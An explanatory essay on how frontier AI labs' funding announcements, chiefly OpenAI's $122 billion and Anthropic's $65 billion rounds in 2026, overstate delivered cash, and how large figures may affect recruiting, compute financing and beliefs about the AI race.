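# Why AI funding announcements favour the largest possible number, and how this affects beliefs about the AI race

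## What does an AI funding figure count, and when is it inflated?

AI companies pay for much of their work by selling shares to investors in batches called funding rounds, and they usually announce each round with one total. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a round of $110 billion in February 2026 and closed it at $122 billion a month later. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced $65 billion in May. These totals can combine cash already received with money due later, money that depends on a future event, and money that investors had previously promised.

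OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Their greatest need is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train a model and then run it for customers. A lab has to train a model before earning revenue from it, and has to reserve chips and buildings long before using them, so many of its bills come due before the income arrives. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic (2026) signed for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI (2026) described its business as a loop in which more compute yields better models, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. Its revenue in March was $2 billion a month. Its infrastructure plans came to more than $1.4 trillion,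 according to Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*, which is 58 years of revenue at that rate. Even with fast growth, outside investors have to cover the costs of the early years.

Rival labs and governments see funding totals as well as investors, and a total is one of the few public facts about what a competitor can afford. Each developer's speed and caution depend partly on what it believes about the others, a pattern known as race dynamics, so a total that overstates a lab's means could push others to hurry. There is little evidence on whether this happens. It is easier to establish how far the totals exceed the actual money, because company filings provide most of the information needed.

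### The terms

The headline figure is the total amount in a funding or investment announcement. Delivered cash is the money the company has received by a stated date. A commitment is a promise to invest, which may be unconditionally binding, binding only if a condition is met, or not binding at all. A tranche is one instalment of an investment paid in stages. A letter of intent sets out a plan to make a deal, usually without obliging anyone to complete it.

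Funding announcements also carry a second large number, the post-money valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by all the shares that exist after the round. Suppose a company has 80 shares and sells 20 new ones at $5 each. It has raised $100, and its post-money valuation is $500, although nobody has handed over more than $100. The valuation before the sale, or pre-money valuation, is $400. In OpenAI's case the pre-money valuation was $730 billion, to which the company added the whole $110 billion to reach $840 billion, and later the whole $122 billion to reach $852 billion. Any doubt about whether the pledged money will come therefore carries over into the valuation. (A higher share price also lifts the recorded value of stakes that earlier investors hold, which accountants call a mark-up.)

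In economics, a signal is an action from which others infer something they cannot see. Outsiders cannot inspect a lab's books or its unreleased models, so they look at who is willing to fund it. A signal is costly if a weak sender could not imitate it. Delivered cash comes close to that standard, since few companies could persuade Amazon to hand over $15 billion. A letter of intent costs the parties far less and deserves less weight.

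### Four ways to exceed the money in hand

The simplest gap arises when a company announces money before receiving it. For example, an investor signs a binding agreement in February to pay in April, July and October, and the company announces the full sum in February. The only doubt is whether the investor can find the money.

With a conditional commitment, the investor owes the money only if the company meets a condition, such as listing its shares on a stock exchange, reaching a technical goal or reorganising itself. The money may arrive in full or never, and it can take years to find out which.

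A non-binding letter of intent is an even weaker commitment, so headlines based on one report a plan that either side can drop. In September 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. A $30 billion stake in the 2026 round later replaced that plan.

The last gap arises when a company counts an earlier pledge again. An investor promises $5 billion in April, and in May the company includes it in the total for a new round. The investor may pay the full $5 billion, but a reader who adds the two announcements together counts it twice.

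A headline funding figure is inflated if it is larger than the new money the company has or is unconditionally owed. Money due later still counts if the investor has no way out of paying. Conditional pledges, letters of intent and pledges the company has counted before do not count, so including them inflates the figure. Calling a figure inflated does not imply that the company was dishonest.

### OpenAI's $110 billion

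Three companies made up the February total. Amazon pledged $50 billion, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and Nvidia pledged $30 billion each.

Amazon and OpenAI jointly announced Amazon's part as an initial $15 billion, with another $35 billion to follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". According to Amazon's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but must buy them once OpenAI meets specified milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. Amazon also disclosed that the obligations end if it has not invested the full amount by December 31, 2028. The $35 billion could therefore arrive as late as 34 months after the announcement, or not at all.

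Outsiders can watch for a stock market listing, but they can't reliably estimate the odds of the milestone being met, because Amazon redacted its definition. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* identified the milestone as a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to buy every remaining share. One report in The Information suggested that the event might be achieving artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

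SoftBank's terms were much plainer. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three tranches of $10 billion each, for April 1, July 1 and October 1. SoftBank did not have the money ready when it signed the binding agreement with OpenAI on February 27. According to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), a month later it arranged a $40 billion bridge facility to pay for the investment. A bridge facility is short-term credit that a borrower uses until it finds lasting finance.

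Om Malik, a San Francisco writer and investor, worked through these documents within days of the announcement in *$110 Billion in Name Only* (2026). He found that on the first day OpenAI had received nothing. Amazon's $15 billion was due on March 31 and SoftBank's first $10 billion on April 1, so the $110 billion headline figure was 4.4 times the $25 billion in cash due by the start of April.

The ratio leaves out Nvidia, for which Malik could find no payment schedule. The omission could matter a good deal. Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia owed OpenAI cash or computing capacity, and on when it paid. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026), for example, treated the $30 billion as money Nvidia had put into OpenAI by late February.

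Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that the company spent $18.6 billion in cash on stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter that ended on April 26. Even if all of it had gone to OpenAI, $11.4 billion of the $30 billion pledge would still have been outstanding in cash. Nvidia also listed $27 billion of unpaid investment commitments, "subject to certain contingencies". Three months later, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had added $31.0 billion to its private holdings over half a year and had another $25 billion of equity commitments still ahead. OpenAI could have received its full $30 billion by July 26, but that would have left about $1 billion for all the other private companies in which Nvidia bought shares. The Next Web counted roughly two dozen private funding rounds in the first four months of the year alone.

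Nvidia's spending kept climbing after that. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported a nearly twelvefold rise in a year. That total is large enough to include the whole $30 billion, but it covers every company Nvidia invested in, and Nvidia's notes on its investments and commitments do not name OpenAI. The cash-flow figures show that Nvidia paid cash for private stakes on this scale, which makes it more likely that OpenAI received at least a large part of the investment in cash, though some could have been paid in computing capacity.

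The ratio of the headline figure to the early cash could be lower than 4.4. If Nvidia had sent OpenAI the entire $18.6 billion before April 1, the early cash would have been $43.6 billion, and the headline figure would have been about 2.5 times that amount. The true ratio is therefore between about 2.5 and 4.4.

### What had arrived by December 2026

OpenAI closed the round on March 31 at $122 billion. The extra $12 billion came from many investment firms and, for the first time, from individuals, who put in over $3 billion through banks. OpenAI used the word "raises" in the title of its statement and the more exact "committed capital" in the first sentence. The total does not include a credit line of about $4.7 billion that OpenAI had not drawn on.

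Amazon paid on schedule. In its first-quarter report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon recorded buying $15.0 billion of OpenAI preferred stock and described the other agreement as an equity commitment letter.

SoftBank made all three payments on time, mostly with borrowed money. It borrowed $10 billion for the April payment and another $10 billion for the July payment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It sold bonds to fund the October payment. The Taiwanese site Newtalk, in *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026), put that sale at $11.1 billion, a world record for a high-yield corporate bond, which pays more interest because lenders see more risk. SoftBank has since repaid the bridge loans and cancelled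 the rest of the loan facility, as the Chinese business site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI since 2024, for about 13% of the company.

| Investor | Pledge | Terms | Confirmed as paid by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, first part | $15 billion | Due March 31, 2026 | $15 billion |
| Amazon, second part | $35 billion | Due on a US listing or a secret milestone; lapses at the end of 2028 | None |
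| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three tranches of $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | No public schedule | Probably a large part; Nvidia gives no separate figure |
| Other investors | $12 billion | Joined by the March 31 closing | No separate figure |
| Total | $122 billion | | At least $45 billion |

The $45 billion is a minimum, or 37% of the closing total. If Nvidia and the smaller investors have all paid in full, the sum is $87 billion, or 71%. Anything above that would have to come from the conditional part of Amazon's investment.

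The "in name only" of Malik's title was therefore accurate for only about a month. It was right on the day of the announcement, and useful for judging how many chips OpenAI could pay for that spring. But by October investors had paid at least two fifths of the original $110 billion in cash, on the dates they had given. The full $110 billion was a much better forecast of what the pledges were worth than zero.

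### Weighing a pledge by its chance of payment

A better guess takes each pledge, multiplies it by the probability that the investor will pay, and adds up the results. With *a* for the amount of a pledge and *p* for its probability of payment, the expected value of a round is

E = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

Take the round as it stood in February. To keep the arithmetic simple, give a probability of 1 to Amazon's first $15 billion, to SoftBank's $30 billion and to Nvidia's $30 billion. For the conditional $35 billion, assume 0.6. That number is purely an illustration, since the secret milestone leaves outsiders with little to base an estimate on. Then

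E = 15 + 30 + 30 + (0.6 × 35) = $96 billion

Each ten-percentage-point change in the last probability changes the expected value by $3.5 billion, so under these assumptions it stays between $75 billion and $110 billion. At a probability of 0.6, the headline figure is 1.15 times the expected value and as much as 4.4 times the early cash. The early cash is more useful to a rival estimating what OpenAI can buy next quarter, while the expected value is more useful for estimating how much backing it has for the next three years.

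The formula ignores delay, and a dollar that arrives at the end of 2028 is worth less to a lab that is short of chips in 2026. At a discount of 10% a year, the $21 billion that Amazon's conditional part adds to the sum would shrink to about $16 billion if Amazon paid on the last possible day. The formula also gives an average, but OpenAI will most likely receive either the whole $35 billion or none of it, and $96 billion describes neither case well. Amazon is also most likely to pay when OpenAI is doing well, because a company in trouble seldom lists its shares or reaches its technical goals. If the business falters, this part of the funding may not arrive when OpenAI needs it.

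One close precedent for judging how likely a conditional pledge is to be paid also involves OpenAI. In March 2025, SoftBank promised to invest up to $40 billion in the company, with $10 billion paid first and up to $30 billion later (SoftBank Group, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). The later payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI failed to complete a restructuring by the end of the year or, in certain circumstances, early in 2026, so half of the $40 billion was conditional. OpenAI met the condition, and SoftBank made its last payment, of $22.5 billion, on December 26 (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). SoftBank supplied $30 billion of the full amount, and outside co-investors it brought in supplied the rest. An estimate made in spring 2025 that excluded the conditional half would have been $20 billion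 too low.

That is a single case, and OpenAI had strong reasons to meet the condition and could largely control whether it did. It supports treating a binding conditional pledge as fairly likely to be fulfilled when the condition is within the company's reach, but it doesn't justify the same estimate for a letter of intent. Nvidia's abandoned plan for up to $100 billion is a good reason to consider those less likely to be fulfilled.

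### Anthropic's $65 billion

Anthropic's Series H funding round of May 2026 was inflated in a different way, by including money that investors had already committed. Anthropic announced $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, and stated in the same announcement that the total included $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers" (the largest cloud computing companies). Amazon had already announced its $5 billion share of this in April, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *What's rarer than a unicorn?* on the day of the Series H announcement.

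New money therefore came to at most $50 billion, so under the definition above the headline figure is inflated by $15 billion, or 23% of the total. The matching excess in OpenAI's $122 billion is at least $35 billion, or 29%. The percentages are close, but OpenAI's $35 billion was newly announced and may never be paid, whereas Anthropic's $15 billion had been announced earlier and investors fully intended to pay it. Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), more than enough to cover the $5 billion in the round.

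Someone tallying Anthropic's funding over the year should subtract the $15 billion only if the tally already includes the earlier announcements. There is no such overlap to subtract for OpenAI, but its $35 billion should be weighted by how likely the money seems to arrive.

### Lawful, disclosed and still too large

In both rounds, a careful reader could have found most of this on the day of the announcement. Amazon and OpenAI gave the $50 billion total and its split into $15 billion and $35 billion in the same sentence. SoftBank published its dates, and Anthropic volunteered the earlier pledges. American securities law forbids statements that mislead investors about facts that matter to them, and a company that prints the conditions beside a large total has a good defence against that charge. Companies also have a fair reason to announce a commitment before it turns into cash, because a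 lab can plan around it and show it to lenders.

Much of the detail came from the investors. OpenAI was then a private company and did not have to publish quarterly accounts, whereas Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank are listed and must report large obligations to their shareholders. SoftBank gave exact dates, while Nvidia reported all its private holdings as one sum. The public's knowledge of a lab's funding therefore depends on who the investor is and how finely it breaks down its figures.

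News reports tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat a funding figure. Yahoo Finance, carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that SoftBank and Nvidia "each invested $30 billion" when SoftBank had paid nothing and had not yet signed for its loan. Other coverage kept the qualifications. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) mentioned the conditional $35 billion in its second paragraph.

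In a February 2026 essay, a few weeks before OpenAI's round, the commentator Malik described an "announcement economy", in which a company declares a massive number, headlines follow, the share price moves, and it then hardly matters whether the deal closes. He gave some striking examples but did not measure how often announced deals fail. The strong version of his idea is hard to square with OpenAI's experience, since SoftBank paid it everything it had pledged in both 2025 and 2026. The weaker version, that the number has its effect when it is announced, whatever the deal's terms, fits the coverage of the $110 billion fairly well. Malik himself had based an article on the headline figure before a reader on social media prompted him to look at the filings.

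## Do larger funding figures help a lab recruit?

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit research lab on December 11, 2015, it announced that its backers had together "committed $1 billion" (OpenAI, 2015). The backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years, and it gave no payment dates or terms. On the same day, Fortune (2015) described the commitment as "$1 billion donated".

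Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead, and his reason became public after he sued the lab. OpenAI (2024) responded to the lawsuit with a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which quotes an email he sent on November 22, 2015. He wanted "a much bigger number than $100M" because he feared "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He added "This is real" and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. The full email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages.

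Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch post and the lab's standard offer letter, which listed a salary of $175,000. Brockman thought it most important that the post appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. In his reply, Musk suggested writing one version for the public and a more detailed one for recruiting, and then brought up the funding figure. On December 8, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

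The emails are rare direct evidence of motive. They show that Musk chose the figure for how it would sound beside richer rivals, in an announcement he regarded as a recruiting tool. They don't show that he meant to deceive anyone, since he called the money real and offered to guarantee it. They also don't show that the number recruited anyone. The nine staff members in the launch post had agreed to join before it was published.

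Most of the money never came. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) lists $137 million in cash donations, about 14% of the headline figure, with less than a third of it from Musk. The lab also received computing credits and discounts worth at least $101.8 million, nearly all from Microsoft and Google, which were not among the launch funders. Musk testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had started to lose trust in the team around 2017. He also argued that he had contributed his reputation, and valued his money and intangible help together at more than $100 million (Ruwitch, 2026).

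OpenAI still had to compete on pay after announcing $1 billion in funding. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay, which he thought would be "a good signal". The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding salary. For nine people that is $900,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the announced figure, but the staff would actually receive it. Musk evidently did not think the $1 billion had convinced leading researchers. Two months later he wrote that the lab needed a significant result within six to nine months so that they would take notice.

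### How a number could lead to a hire

A large figure could make a job more attractive by suggesting that the lab will survive, that its researchers will have plenty of compute, or that its shares will be valuable.

A large funding figure can reassure people leaving secure jobs that a lab will survive. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was courting in early 2016, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google, by Brockman's account. OpenAI had launched with $1 billion in announced funding and modest spending plans, so it looked unlikely to run out of money. But a lab can only pay salaries with money it has received. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding in late 2017, about two years after the launch, during a dispute over who would control the organisation, and Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

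A researcher with few chips can test few ideas, so the important figure for a recruit is the lab's research compute per researcher. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on compute, uses half for research and employs 2,000 researchers. Each researcher has an average of $5 million of compute a year. If the lab hires another 1,000 researchers without buying more chips, the average falls to $3.3 million. A candidate therefore learns little from a headline figure without knowing how much of the money will arrive, how much of it will be spent running models for customers, and how fast the lab is hiring.

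The third attraction, equity, was not open to OpenAI at first, because a non-profit has no shares to give. It offered stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran, or in Musk's SpaceX. In February 2016 Brockman explained how the lab valued a $125,000 bonus paid in Y Combinator stock. Staff would wait eight years before they could sell, and the lab discounted the stock by 20% for each year of waiting, so the same bonus would be worth

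$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000

at the end. Brockman rounded this to $750,000 and remarked that "This number sounds a lot more impressive", though he conceded that the stock was hard to value.

OpenAI's founders later decided they needed a for-profit company to attract top talent and raise large sums, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) recounted. OpenAI gave the same two reasons for the restructuring it completed in 2025.

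### What a higher valuation does to an equity offer

Suppose a lab has 80 million shares, each priced at $2.50, and offers an engineer $400,000 in equity. That is 160,000 shares, or 0.2% of the company. The lab then raises $100 million by selling 20 million new shares at $5 each, for a post-money valuation of $500 million.

The engineer's shares are now worth $800,000 on paper. Because the share price has doubled, a colleague who joins after the round with the same $400,000 offer gets only 80,000 shares, or 0.08% of the company. The lab could instead keep offering 160,000 shares and advertise the package as worth $800,000. In both cases the higher valuation helps the lab recruit, but the newcomer has less room to profit from later growth than the first engineer had.

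The round also dilutes the first engineer, whose stake falls from 0.2% to 0.16%. If *F* is the money raised and *V* the post-money valuation, the new investors own *F*/*V* of the company and every earlier stake shrinks by that fraction, which here is 100/500, or a fifth. The engineer loses nothing on the day of the round, because the company has gained $100 million in cash. But the engineer ends up poorer unless the company, at the time of sale, is worth at least 1/(1 − *F*/*V*) times what it would have been worth without the round, or 1.25 times in this example.

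Very high valuations keep this dilution small. OpenAI's $122 billion round at an $852 billion valuation dilutes earlier holders by 14%, so the money has to make the company about 17% more valuable for them to break even. Anthropic's $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation dilutes its earlier holders by 7%. If Amazon never pays its conditional $35 billion, OpenAI will not issue the corresponding shares, and OpenAI's dilution will be smaller than the headline figure implies.

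The paper value can mislead staff, because investors often buy shares with better terms than employees get. Kuhn gives the example of Square, a payments company with a headline valuation of $6 billion. The valuation was based on the price one investor had paid for shares with a "ratchet", a term that compensates the investor if the share price is later lower than expected. Square's employees had options on ordinary shares, which lacked that protection and were worth much less.

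*Equity illusions* (Aran and Murciano-Goroff, 2025) found that startup employees commonly respond to economically irrelevant signals about equity and misread important ones. Research described in Harvard Business Review's *When It Comes to Compensation, More Equity Isn't Always Better* (2023) found that people gave up more cash pay when an offer contained more shares, even if the total value was the same. Neither study tested funding totals, but people who can mistake more shares for more pay could plausibly make a similar mistake with a larger valuation.

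### The AngelList experiment

An experiment on AngelList Talent, a site where startups advertise jobs, came closer to testing whether funding news attracts applicants. Between February 5 and April 7, 2020, the site added badges to some of its search results. One badge, with wording such as "Same Investor as Amazon", marked startups backed by any of 23 leading venture capital firms. The other, "Recently Funded", marked startups that had raised money in the past six months.

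Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?*, analysed 15,221 AngelList searches by 8,187 American users, which returned 17,069 startups. AngelList switched each badge on for a random half of its users, independently of the other badge, and the other half never saw it on any startup. Every badge shown was true. Because some users saw a startup with its badge and others saw the same startup without it, the researchers could separate the effect of the information from the quality of the company.

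The investor badge raised the chance of a click by 0.54 percentage points, a 30% increase over the usual rate, and the chance of a completed application by 67%. Startups followed up with applicants who had seen the badge about as often as with other applicants, which suggests that the badge did not simply attract weak candidates. AngelList could not observe who was hired.

The recent-funding badge had no statistically significant effect on clicks or applications. Bernstein and colleagues concluded in their abstract that the information "has no effect", but their data don't support a claim that strong. They estimated that the badge raised clicks by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.57. That range includes both zero and an effect as large as that of the investor badge. The estimate is imprecise partly because only 4% of the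 search results were for recently funded startups.

The results for some subgroups look quite different:

| Group | Investor badge: change in clicks, in points (standard error) | Recent-funding badge: change in clicks, in points (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All users and startups | +0.54 (0.11) | +0.18 (0.20) |
| Early-stage startups | +0.94 (0.19) | −0.11 (0.23) |
| Late-stage startups | +0.33 (0.14) | +0.74 (0.35) |
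| Users with a graduate degree | +0.62 (0.24) | +1.20 (0.45) |
| Users without one | +0.53 (0.13) | −0.08 (0.23) |

Recent funding did attract clicks to late-stage startups and from people with graduate degrees, the groups most like frontier labs and their researchers. Both results are statistically significant, but the study reports click estimates for ten subgroups, and one or two of those can easily look significant by chance. Completed applications to late-stage startups also rose, but not significantly. The subgroup results suggest that recent funding may sometimes matter, but the evidence is weak.

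The null result is even weaker evidence about the effect of a round's size. The badge showed users that a startup had recently raised money, but not how much. Of the startups, 77% employed 50 people or fewer, and many users would not have known who funded them. A researcher weighing an offer from OpenAI already knows that the company has raised a great deal, and is left to wonder how much of the money is real and what the lab will do with it. AngelList did not test either question.

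The finding about investors probably carries over better, although its effect was nearly three times as large for early-stage startups as for late-stage ones. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023) found a similar pattern among employers rated on the review site Glassdoor. It compared employers whose average ratings fell just above or just below a rounding threshold, so nearly identical firms displayed different scores. The displayed score affected how well firms attracted workers, most strongly for small, private and less established ones.

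A large figure or a famous backer should therefore help most when a lab is unknown, as OpenAI was in 2015. So Musk's claim that his reputation was worth something to the lab is plausible, whether or not his valuation of it is right. By 2026 OpenAI hardly needed SoftBank's name to persuade an engineer that it was a serious company. If the $110 billion helped OpenAI recruit, it more likely did so through compute and the share price.

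### What moves researchers between labs

The best public evidence on recruiting frontier researchers comes from Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025, and most of it concerns pay. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2025) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was opening talks at a minimum of $2 million a year, mostly in equity. Das later said that offers to people at big AI labs exceeded $10 million a year. Meta offered one candidate up to $1.5 billion over six years or more, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Meta's shares are publicly traded, so recruits can sell them once they vest. A private lab that wants to match such an offer in equity has to persuade recruits that its shares are worth the stated price, which gives it a strong reason to want a high valuation.

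The Information reported that Zuckerberg connected the hundreds of billions of dollars he planned to spend on data centres with Meta's ability to attract researchers. In remarks quoted by Windows Central, he said recruits were asking for "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). He had used the same approach in January 2024, when he announced that Meta was buying 350,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2024) interpreted that number as a message to researchers. Meta was announcing spending plans, not a funding round, but a candidate would draw much the same conclusion from either.

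Zuckerberg had an interest in saying that people came for the chips rather than the money. His account is still plausible, especially for university researchers. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

Candidates' own accounts are harder to find, and some of the most specific evidence is a decade old. In his February 2016 email, Brockman reported that Andrew Tulloch, then at Facebook on $800,000 a year, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house. Brockman did not mention either man asking about the $1 billion. Stated reasons may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Of the 93 AngelList users who gave feedback on the recent-funding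 badge, 82 called it helpful, yet the badge had no clear effect on what users did.

Recruits can also find out whether a lab keeps its promises. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* cites a former insider who said some new AI staff were frustrated at having to compete internally for resources Meta had promised them, including computing power. Meta replied that it believed its new lab had the most compute per researcher in the industry. Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, but new employees learn within weeks how many chips they can use, and rival labs are ready to hire any who feel misled.

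## How do large figures help a lab obtain computing capacity?

AI labs mostly use chips in buildings that other companies own. In late 2025, OpenAI was still renting its Nvidia chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Builders have to put up the buildings years before a lab pays to use them, usually with borrowed money, so they and their lenders need to believe from the start that the lab will be able to pay.

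SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will, for example, build and own a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, and rent it to OpenAI for up to 20 years. SB Energy has to secure land and electricity, then persuade lenders to lend against the rent they expect from OpenAI, and then build. The companies signed in August 2026. According to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026), OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the eventual 8 gigawatts, in 2028. The rest requires new power plants and transmission lines.

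Chip makers take a similar risk. Nvidia orders components more than a year ahead, often under contracts it can't cancel (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). If a customer scales back, Nvidia may be left with unsold stock.

Lenders have good reason to hesitate over a tenant like OpenAI because it has no investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes frontier labs as growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support. Such doubts raise the cost of borrowing. Kahn (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that startups financing data centres have paid interest of up to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft. At the 15% rate, a $10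 billion loan costs $600 million to $900 million more a year in interest.

### How a pledge can make itself true

An investment by a rich supplier can ease those doubts. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared it to parents co-signing a mortgage. Kahn reported that with Nvidia's backing, OpenAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, could borrow at rates closer to those of Microsoft or Google. Cheaper loans pay for more construction, and the lab can use the new capacity to serve more customers, whose payments cover the rent on it. If lenders act on an announcement before any of this has happened, their loans can help make the announcement accurate.

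The effect is strongest when each backer is waiting for the others. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion for a data centre and asks ten backers for $1 billion each. The centre opens only if all ten pay. If it opens, each backer gets back $1.3 billion. If it doesn't, a backer that paid recovers $0.4 billion from the sale of the land and the half-finished building. Let *q* be the probability, in one backer's estimate, that the other nine will all pay. Paying is worthwhile if

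1.3*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) > 1

which means that *q* has to be greater than two thirds.

A backer that puts the chance at 0.5 expects to get back only $0.85 billion, and refuses. If all ten think alike, nobody pays and a profitable data centre never gets built. If a well-known company then announces a large investment in the future tenant, and every backer's estimate rises to 0.8, the expected return becomes $1.12 billion and all ten pay. The centre opens because each backer now thinks the others are more likely to pay, even though its costs and customers are the same as before.

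A guarantee reduces each backer's loss from failure. If a solvent company promises to bring each backer's recovery up to $0.85 billion, the probability of success that backers require falls from two thirds to one third, and even those who think the chance is one half will pay. If all ten pay, the guarantor doesn't have to spend anything.

An announcement can't secure funding for a project with too few customers unless it also misleads the backers about demand. If the finished centre returned only $0.9 billion to each backer, paying would lose them money at any value of *q*. The centre also needs electricity, which an announcement doesn't supply, and Nvidia has warned its shareholders that building the power supply takes years. It is also hard to show that a particular announcement led to a particular data centre, because nobody can observe what the lenders would have done without the announcement.

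### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The announcement said that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The companies planned the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026 and expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks". They therefore publicized the $100 billion figure before Nvidia owed OpenAI anything under the letter. That afternoon, Fortune published *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI just days after pledging $5 billion* (Lichtenberg, 2025). The headline implied that Nvidia was already paying, although the article mentioned the letter of intent and the stages.

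Working out the details took much longer than weeks. In a quarterly filing quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI. On December 2, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." She added that Nvidia's forecast of roughly $500 billion in demand for its current and next chips in 2025 and 2026 did not include the deal.

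At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). That weekend in Taipei, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*, 2026). He said OpenAI had "invited" Nvidia to invest up to that much, and Nvidia would go "one step at a time". Huang was right legally, but the joint announcement in September had described Nvidia's own intention to invest, which is a good deal stronger than an invitation.

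Nvidia's actual pledge was $30 billion, which OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) listed as part of the lab's new funding round on February 27. A week later, Huang said that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). He explained that OpenAI planned to go public, so Nvidia might not have another chance to invest. The doubts inside Nvidia that the Journal reported may also explain the smaller investment.

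OpenAI's plans for Nvidia hardware held up better than the funding. By August 2026, Nvidia counted about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned OpenAI commitments through 2030, more than the 10 gigawatts in the letter. The letter may have helped by convincing developers that OpenAI would be a lasting customer, but demand for AI might equally have produced the same orders without it.

### What the lenders wanted

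The lenders behind the Ohio campus needed a firmer commitment than a letter of intent. Less than five months after OpenAI closed its $122 billion funding round, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected to the site. It will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase.

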